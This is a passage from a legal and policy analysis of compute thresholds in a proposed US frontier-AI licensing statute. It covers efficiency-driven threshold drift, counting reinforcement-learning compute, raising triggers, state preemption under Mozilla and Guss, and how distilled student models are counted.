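The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year. It also concludes that anyone monitoring for a fixed level of ability has to watch ever smaller amounts of compute.

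*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a slower rate. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

| Yearly reduction | What 10^26 becomes after two years | Time for a tenfold reduction |
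|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 20 times (LLaMA 3.1 family alone) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

The lowest rate is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the trigger, and did not test reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in training help more as runs get larger. This also weakens the sixfold estimate, which assumes the same rate at every scale.

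The rate may also have changed since early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, as Cotra and Denain describe. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability have not sped up to match. The newer data give reason to doubt that progress has slowed, but they do not provide a new estimate to replace the sixfold figure.

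Even the threefold rate would be a serious problem for a statute. If Congress took two years to pass a bill with a trigger of 10^26 operations, developers could by then reach the capability it meant to cover with about 10^25 operations.

### How ordinary models rise above it

Better hardware and larger budgets, by contrast, push models toward the compute trigger. *Mechanisms* estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, a company that can afford a run of 5 × 10^25 operations today would pass 10^26 in less than three years without spending more, and most leading developers are spending much more.

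Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, it expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research group GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to treat such counts with caution. When developers do not publish their compute, researchers have to infer it. To find candidates above 10^25, for example, Epoch AI searched for models whose test scores matched those of models already known to be above that threshold. This is a sensible way to start a search, but threshold drift makes it less reliable because each year a high score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run.

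A model trained with 10^26 operations using the methods of 2029 will be much more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today. It may therefore be harmful even if it seems ordinary beside the more capable models of its time. Officials will be tempted to raise the trigger as more models exceed it, and they may have good reasons to do so, such as a shortage of examiners or better defenses against cyberattacks. But those reasons do not show that the models have become safe.

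### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Pretraining used to account for nearly all of a model's training compute. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates many attempts at a task, and developers may train on only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six.

Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 50 trillion tokens, has it generate 100 trillion tokens of attempts, and trains it on the best 10 trillion of those.

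| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best attempts | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.12 × 10^26 |

The model is above the trigger if the attempts count, but if they don't, its total is 7.2 × 10^25, well below the trigger. The July FRONTIER Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts because reinforcement learning cannot work without them. A regulation should still say whether they count, since the answer could decide which government regulates the model.

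Users can make a trained model more capable by letting it work longer. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computation during a test changed how difficult a task it could solve. A count of training operations omits this computation. Congress could count computation during use toward the trigger, but whether a model needed a license would then depend partly on what its customers did. The hospital in case C, for example, might push its model over the threshold by running it ten times as long on hard diagnoses. A court could reasonably conclude from such a trigger that Congress meant to regulate use as well as development, and that conclusion would widen the preempted field.

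### A trigger that officials can raise but not lower

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 U.S. House text, lets the Under Secretary for AI Security "increase" the compute trigger by regulation. The Under Secretary must review the trigger at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. No provision allows a decrease, which could bring more models under the Act. By contrast, the labor board may take on more disputes than its 1959 standards cover, but not fewer.

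The criteria for setting the trigger are poorly suited to a power that only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Advances in algorithms are the main reason to lower a trigger. An official who found that models like B had become dangerous could refuse to raise the trigger and explain why, but only Congress could bring B under the law.

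The criteria could also affect the dispute over what the bill's preemption clause covers. Under the bill's definition, only a frontier model can present catastrophic risk, and the trigger determines which models are frontier models. B's developer could argue that this makes section 3(f) circular unless "catastrophic risk" has its everyday meaning there, and that the term should have the same meaning in the clause barring state disclosure rules. The state could answer that the official can only remove models from coverage. The official therefore needs to ask whether models already covered present catastrophic risk, and the bill's definition works for that question.

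Suppose the Under Secretary raises the trigger to 10^27. Model A, at 3 × 10^26, is now at less than a third of the trigger, as B was before. Its developer no longer owes a transparency report or incident reports for A, and the Secretary of Commerce can no longer suspend A in an emergency. If the company has another model above 10^27, it keeps its federal duties for that model. The change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise after it takes effect, so the developer would still have to report a theft of A's weights that happened the day before the change took effect.

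States would regain power over A in two of the bill's three covered areas, disclosure and outside audits, because both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which A no longer meets. California, New York and Illinois would not need to pass new laws, because a preempted statute stays on the books and their laws still have a trigger of 10^26. The third area, incident reporting, refers to incidents "involving an AI model". If a court read those words broadly, the states would remain excluded, and no one would have to report a theft of A's weights to any government.

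The Under Secretary can also raise the financial thresholds for large developers, with different results for the states. Suppose A's developer has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years and the Under Secretary raises the spending threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion. Federal law no longer requires the developer to publish a risk framework or hire an auditor, but A is still a frontier model, so the clause still covers state disclosure and audit rules.

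| Change | Federal duties for A | State framework and audit rules | State incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger rises to 10^27 | All end | Return | Return on the narrow reading only |
| Spending threshold rises to $2 billion | Framework and audit end | Stay barred | Stay barred |

An official who wanted to exempt mid-sized developers from federal audits without exposing them to state audits would therefore raise the spending threshold and leave the compute trigger unchanged.

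### Can an agency give up authority and still exclude the states?

The Under Secretary might raise the trigger and add that states should not regulate the models that no longer need a license. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried something similar with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which it can regulate closely, and imposed net neutrality rules. An order it adopted in December 2017 reclassified broadband as an information service, over which it has much less power, repealed most of the rules, and barred states from imposing similar or stricter ones.

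In *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules. The majority reasoned that an agency with no authority to regulate a subject cannot exclude the states from it. The FCC could not rely on a federal policy of deregulation unless Congress had empowered it to impose that policy on states. Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point, arguing that the FCC's power to choose light regulation would mean little if every state could undo the choice. The majority left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the order.

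Later courts followed the same reasoning. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's net neutrality law. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld a New York law requiring providers to offer low-income customers broadband for as little as $15 a month. The FCC restored its classification and rules in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit set that order aside in January 2025, holding that broadband is an information service. That ruling left the FCC with little power over net neutrality, while California's law remained in force.

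These rulings would help a state regulate A after the trigger rose. The Under Secretary would no longer have authority over A's safety, so a statement telling states not to regulate A would have no legal force of its own. The rulings would help even more with B, which the Under Secretary never had authority to regulate. B's developer also could not rely on *Ray* to claim that officials had considered lowering the trigger and decided against it, because section 3(f) does not let them lower it.

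But *Mozilla* limits what an agency can do on its own, and Congress itself wrote the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. If that clause covers incident reports about every AI model, it binds the states whether or not the Under Secretary has authority over A. The state would have to persuade a court to read the clause more narrowly, and *Mozilla* is little help with that.

If the statute let officials move the trigger in either direction, A's developer would have a somewhat better argument. The developer could say that the agency still had authority over A but had chosen not to use it, as the labor board did in *Guss*. The net neutrality cases suggest this argument might fail. The FCC could also have tried to change its classification back, but the *Mozilla* majority looked at the authority the FCC had under the classification then in force. But *Guss* is a Supreme Court decision, and a court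 that saw the license as part of a comprehensive federal scheme might follow *Guss* instead.

### Repairing the trigger

More frequent review is the simplest improvement. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year. With a two-year cycle and 180 days' notice, a new trigger could take about two and a half years to replace the old one. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 88 in that time, compared with about 15 under a yearly cycle with the same notice. More frequent review alone would not bring B under the license, though, if officials could only raise the trigger.

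Power to lower the trigger would let officials bring B under federal law, but it would also let them displace state law by regulation. If the trigger fell from 10^26 to 10^25, a state that had been auditing B might have to stop, so the statute should keep state rules in force until the new federal duties apply. Lowering the trigger also has diminishing returns. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, officials would have to lower it to 2.8 × 10^24 within two years. It would then cover many models that used older or less efficient methods and were not especially capable.

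Anthropic's proposal adds a test of the developer's size. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Model B would be covered if its developer spent $3 billion a year, but an identical model trained by a startup with a $200 million budget would not. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower trigger to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that a trigger of 10^26 alone had left out the Hugging Face incident, an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI on a site for sharing AI models (analyzed in Barry, 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so the incident is weaker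 evidence than Anthropic's own models.

The FRONTIER Act's financial tests cannot cover B's developer, because they apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute trigger. A trigger based on spending alone would cover B's developer if the company was large, however efficiently it trained. Research budgets also include salaries and failed experiments, so they should fall more slowly than the cost of a single training run. Spending is easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts.

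Such a trigger would, however, change what a court thought Congress was regulating. If the license belonged to the company instead of the model, a developer could argue that the preempted field included the safety of everything the company built, down to a small homework chatbot. If a court agreed, a state could regulate a startup's homework chatbot but not an identical one from OpenAI. Congress could prevent this by using spending to select the companies and limiting their federal duties, and any preemption, to models that meet a separate capability test. The financial tests would also need some protection against companies frequently moving in and out of coverage, like the band for investment advisers, because the FRONTIER Act recalculates each company's three-year totals every month.

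Each of these triggers would miss some dangerous models, but Congress could leave those to the states by preempting state rules only for models that have federal duties in the same subject area. The states could then regulate B immediately, and they would regain authority over A as soon as its federal duties ended, whether officials had raised the compute trigger or the spending threshold. The 1959 fix gave states a similar power over labor disputes that the federal board declined to hear. Once its federal duties ended, A's developer might face several sets of state rules instead of one federal set, and officials would have to weigh that burden before raising a threshold.

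## A small model distilled from a licensed one

Model D has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text from model A. Its training took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, far below a 10^26 trigger, so by that measure alone D needs no license. But officials could also count some of the computation used to train A, or they could ignore compute and ask where D's abilities came from.

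### How a model's outputs carry its abilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the classic form of distillation, the developer trains the smaller model, called the student, to match the probabilities of the larger one, called the teacher. With A as teacher and D as student, training reduces

L = −Σ p_A(v) × log p_D(v)

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and p_A and p_D are the probabilities that A and D give it. Suppose a sentence about a patient's symptoms could end in "flu", "cold" or "fracture", and A gives these 60%, 38% and almost nothing. Ordinary text would show D only one ending. A's probabilities also show that a cold is a reasonable guess and a fracture is not.

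Companies rarely sell access to the full list of probabilities, so an outside developer usually collects A's written answers and trains D to predict them like any other text. This still takes less compute than learning by trial and error. If D solves a hard problem only once in a thousand tries, reinforcement learning needs about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from, while A may supply a worked solution on its first attempt.

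Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, pruning deletes some of its weights, and merging combines the weights of several models. A developer needs A's weights to keep its abilities by any of these methods, but needs only A's outputs for distillation. The methods can overlap, since developers often distill by fine-tuning an existing small model on a stronger model's answers.

D's compute is low because both factors in the formula are small. If A has 1 trillion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, D has 1/143 of the parameters and 1/25 of the tokens, so training it took about 1/3,600 of the operations.

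### How much ability survives

In its January 2025 technical report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a useful test. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them worked reasoning problems. One of the models had 7 billion parameters, like D.

| Test | R1 | 7-billion-parameter student | Student's score as a share of R1's |
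|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 97.3% | 92.8% | 95% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 79.8% | 55.5% | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 49.1% | 69% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 65.9% | 37.6% | 57% |

The student nearly matched R1 on the easiest test and fell well behind on the harder ones. Its science result is weaker than it looks, because guessing on the multiple-choice science test scores 25%. DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, using a 32-billion-parameter model. The distilled version scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition, and the reinforcement learning version scored 47.0%.

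Not all of this ability came from R1, because the 7-billion-parameter student started as an Alibaba Qwen model that already specialized in mathematics. These models are also old now, and the tests do not measure biological or hacking ability. Earlier, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that human raters liked the output of small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, but that the models improved little on tasks those answers did not cover.

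So D is probably weaker than A overall, and its strengths depend on what its developer asked A. A small model also has less room to store obscure facts, which may limit its help with biology more than its help with programming. But D could still be more dangerous than A in some uses, despite its lower test scores, if it helps with attacks that A refuses to help with. Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier system's capabilities without its safety guardrails.

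### Three counting rules

A statute could count only the student model's compute, add compute from the teacher model, or go by lineage, meaning whether the student descends from a licensed model, regardless of compute. Compute from the teacher could mean either of two very different amounts.

At two operations per parameter for each token, generating D's training text with A took 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly 50 times what D's own training took, but still far below the trigger. D's developer would have to collect about 50 trillion tokens from A before generating them alone took 10^26 operations.

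| Rule | Operations attributed to D | Inside a field limited to models above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| D's training only | 8.4 × 10^22 | No |
| D's training and the cost of A's answers | 4.1 × 10^24 | No |
| D's training and all of A's training | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Lineage | Irrelevant | Yes, if the statute brings A's students into the field |

Real distillation campaigns may use much less text than D did. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models. Generating 10 billion tokens with a model of A's size takes about 2 × 10^22 operations, too few to matter under any of the proposed triggers. Counting the compute used to generate A's answers would not bring D up to even the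 10^25-operation trigger in Anthropic's draft bill.

Adding all of A's training compute to the student's total has the opposite problem, because it covers too many models. If a hobbyist fine-tuned a tiny model on a thousand of A's answers, that model would count as having used more than 3 × 10^26 operations. Unless the rule requires a minimum share of the student's training text to come from A, the compute threshold works as a lineage rule that covers any model trained on A's output.

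### Which rule each text adopts

The House text of H.R. 9925, the July FRONTIER Act, counts the "original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification of "a preceding foundation model". D has its own weights, so its developer did not modify A. On the natural reading, only D's training counts, which leaves D far below the trigger.

The result would differ for a pruned model. Suppose A's weights are public and a hobbyist deletes nine-tenths of them, then repairs the damage with 10^22 operations of further training. Because the hobbyist has modified a preceding model, the compute count most naturally includes the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train A. The pruned model would then be a frontier model even if it performed worse than D. The hobbyist could still deny being a frontier developer, because the bill defines one as an entity that has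 trained a frontier model "using" the required quantity of computing power, and the hobbyist used far less.

Section 8(d)(3) of the bill does cover models derived from A, but only after the Secretary of Commerce has issued an emergency order. An order suspending A would also apply to modified versions of A, including fine-tuned, pruned and merged ones, and to any model "trained, in substantial part," on A's outputs, weights or internal representations. Distilled models are covered only if they are developed after the Secretary serves the order, a limit that does not apply to modified versions.

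Suppose the Secretary suspends A on March 1. If D's developer finished D in February, the order does not automatically cover D. If the developer trains D in April on answers saved earlier from A, the order covers the model but probably not the developer. The order binds A's developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A company that secretly copied A is usually not working with A's developer. The section would therefore mainly stop A's developer from distilling A into a smaller model and releasing the result. It would not put D's developer under general federal supervision.

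The bill also leaves "in substantial part" undefined. D would qualify because all of its training text came from A, but DeepSeek's experiment shows how hard other cases could be. Even if its 800,000 examples had averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would have totaled only 8 billion tokens, and Alibaba had trained the underlying Qwen models on as many as 18 trillion. The examples transformed the student's reasoning but would have made up less than 0.05 percent of its training text. A court would find that contribution trivial if it counted tokens, but would probably find it substantial if it looked at the change in ability.

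According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's RAISE Act originally counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one at a compute cost above $5 million. A client alert on JD Supra gives the Act's definition of distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities".

The clause would probably not have covered D. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training D costs about $120,000. That cost could have passed $5 million only if it included the cost of A's answers. The Act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so the clause mostly covered small models that large developers distilled from their own large ones.

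Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended Act dropped the distillation clause and the dollar-cost threshold but kept the 10^26 test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), nine months before the Act was due to take effect. None of the three state frontier laws now covers D, so a state that wanted to regulate it would need new legislation.

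The European Union comes closest to counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. The recitals of its AI Act include synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of A's total is 10^26 operations, so even if officials treated distillation as a modification, D would be far below that threshold.

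Officials would more naturally treat D as a new model. The guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. D's own training falls just short of the lower figure. Adding the compute used to generate A's answers puts D between the two, so its developer would probably owe the basic documentation duties but not the stricter safety ones. Counting A's answers makes a difference in Europe mainly because the lower threshold is a thousandth of the American one.

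### What a lineage rule would do to the states

Suppose Congress required a license for every model trained in substantial part on a licensed model's outputs, and a court held that federal law occupied the field of licensed models. If there were 30 licensed models and 200 outside developers had distilled each one, the agency would have 6,000 more models to examine, many from companies with a handful of employees. Every state would lose authority over those models, including the states where they were developed and used.

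The number could keep growing. Someone might train a model on D's answers without ever using A. The public web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer who collects web pages may train partly on A's output without knowing it. As with nuclear byproduct material, a definition based on origin would need a clear end point. Here it would also need a minimum share of training text and probably a test of what the student can do.

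The agency would soon want to exempt harmless student models. If it did so only by choosing not to examine them, their developers might end up like Guss, the small manufacturer that the federal labor board declined to regulate and Utah was not allowed to regulate. An exemption from the license should therefore expressly return authority to the states.

A lineage rule would also let companies choose their regulator. Model B's developer could include enough of A's answers in its next training run for the model to qualify as a student of A, then argue that California no longer had authority over it. That would be attractive if the federal duties for students were light. Under a compute rule, a company could cross the threshold only by paying for a much larger training run.

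A compute rule leaves D entirely to the states, along with distilled models much more capable than D. Distilled models may improve as their teachers do, which adds to threshold drift. Most states have no staff who could test such models. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which advises a California working group, suggests a sensible compromise in which one set of paperwork can cover several similar models, but rules against specific dangers may have to extend to distilled ones. A federal statute could follow this by giving officials power over a distilled model with a proven dangerous ability and displacing state rules only for that danger.

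### Proving where a model came from

The best evidence of D's lineage is its developer's training data, followed by the records A's developer keeps of who asked A for what. Cloud companies' records would help less, because training D takes only about 58,000 chip-hours, which is easy to miss among a large customer's other work. California's failed SB 1047 would have put duties on compute providers, as CSIS notes, but a duty on the company selling access to A would be more useful here.

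Even those sales records may not identify the real user. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies buying access through resellers that remove information about the user, and through a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations". The companies allegedly spread requests across several providers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts, since each provider may see only a fraction of the requests.

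D's behavior is weaker evidence. If D calls itself A or repeats an unusual mistake of A's, it may have learned to do so from A's answers on the public web. A's developer could plant rare patterns in its answers and look for them in other models, but paraphrasing the answers might remove them.

A court deciding whether federal law covered a particular model would need to know which version of the model the evidence concerned. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The allegation might be true of later versions of DeepSeek's models, which kept the same names, but it cannot be true of the original R1.

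To escape a state law under a lineage rule, D's developer would often have to prove that it had distilled D from A. It has the records to do so, but it might also be admitting that it broke A's terms of service. A state defending its law would be arguing that D was not distilled from A.

Congress should be careful about using those terms of service to define the class. H.R. 8283, a pending bill against the theft of AI models, defines improper extraction largely by whether someone violated terms of service, and the Center for Data Innovation considers this too broad. In a licensing statute, such a definition could also let A's developer decide which students belonged to the federal field by permitting or forbidding distillation in its contracts.

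### Open weights and foreign developers

If A's developer publishes its weights, anyone can run A privately to generate training text, leaving no sales records. The advisory's list for Moonshot AI, one of the six accused companies, includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot did not need a proxy to use it. A lineage rule that covered models distilled from open ones would apply to many developers who had done nothing secretive.

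Once D is published, its developer can't recall the copies, and someone in another state may retrain one to remove any safeguards. State law can still apply to companies that host D for local customers and to a hospital that installs it. They are often easier to find than the developer, and a rule about their own use of D would be easier to defend against a claim that a federal law on model development preempts it.

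Foreign models can compete with American ones and still fall far below the trigger. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/30 of 10^26. The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. This objection in effect adds the teacher's contribution in dollars. The example of D suggests that adding it in operations would still leave such models below 10^26.

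China rejected the accusations. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and the advisory also describes it as legitimate and useful. The dispute is about hidden access and the scale of the copying, which the ministry's description of the technique does not address.

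The advisory does not preempt any state law, because it only makes accusations and recommendations. A state law aimed at Chinese models could still conflict with federal foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress had given the President flexible power over sanctions on Burma, and the state law undercut that power. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's reply came ahead of planned talks with the United States. If Congress gave the President similar power to punish foreign companies for distillation, a state boycott of those companies could interfere with such talks and be preempted under *Crosby*. A state safety rule that treated Chinese and American models alike would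 be much less likely to be preempted on this ground.

### Could a state regulate D but not A?

Suppose a state forbids developers to release any model that can substantially help someone make a pathogen until an outside laboratory has tested the model. The rule does not mention compute or whether the model was derived from another.

| Federal law | State rule applied to A | State rule applied to D |
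|---|---|---|
| License silent about states; field is models above 10^26 | Falls | Stands |
| License silent about states; field is catastrophic risk from any model | Falls | Falls |
| June draft, which bars state rules on model development | Falls | Falls |
| July FRONTIER Act | Falls | Stands |
| License that follows lineage and occupies the field of licensed models | Falls | Falls |

The July FRONTIER Act treats D as it treats B. It bars state audit rules only for frontier models, but its wording on incident reports is looser and might still displace a state duty to report stolen weights. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the MONITOR Act preempts stronger state laws, so both should leave the state free to test D.

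D's developer might argue that federal officials had already dealt with D's abilities when they licensed A. That argument is weak if the license approved A together with A's safeguards. The FDA had examined the catheter at issue in *Riegel*, but no federal official examined D. If officials had licensed A on condition that its developer monitor every user, making D freely downloadable could defeat that condition, and state testing of D would help the federal scheme.

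The argument would be stronger if A's developer had also made D and the license covered both models. Federal officials might then have tested D and approved its release, in which case a state ban would contradict that decision. The state would need to read the license to find out whether it covered D.

The state should also avoid using the distilled model as a reason to regulate the licensed one. A law requiring the licensed model's developer to prevent distillation would govern how that company offers the model, so it would be preempted if federal law occupied the field of developing and releasing models above the threshold. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the state could probably require the developer to prevent distillation, but it could not make the company disclose how well its defenses keep catastrophic capabilities from being copied.
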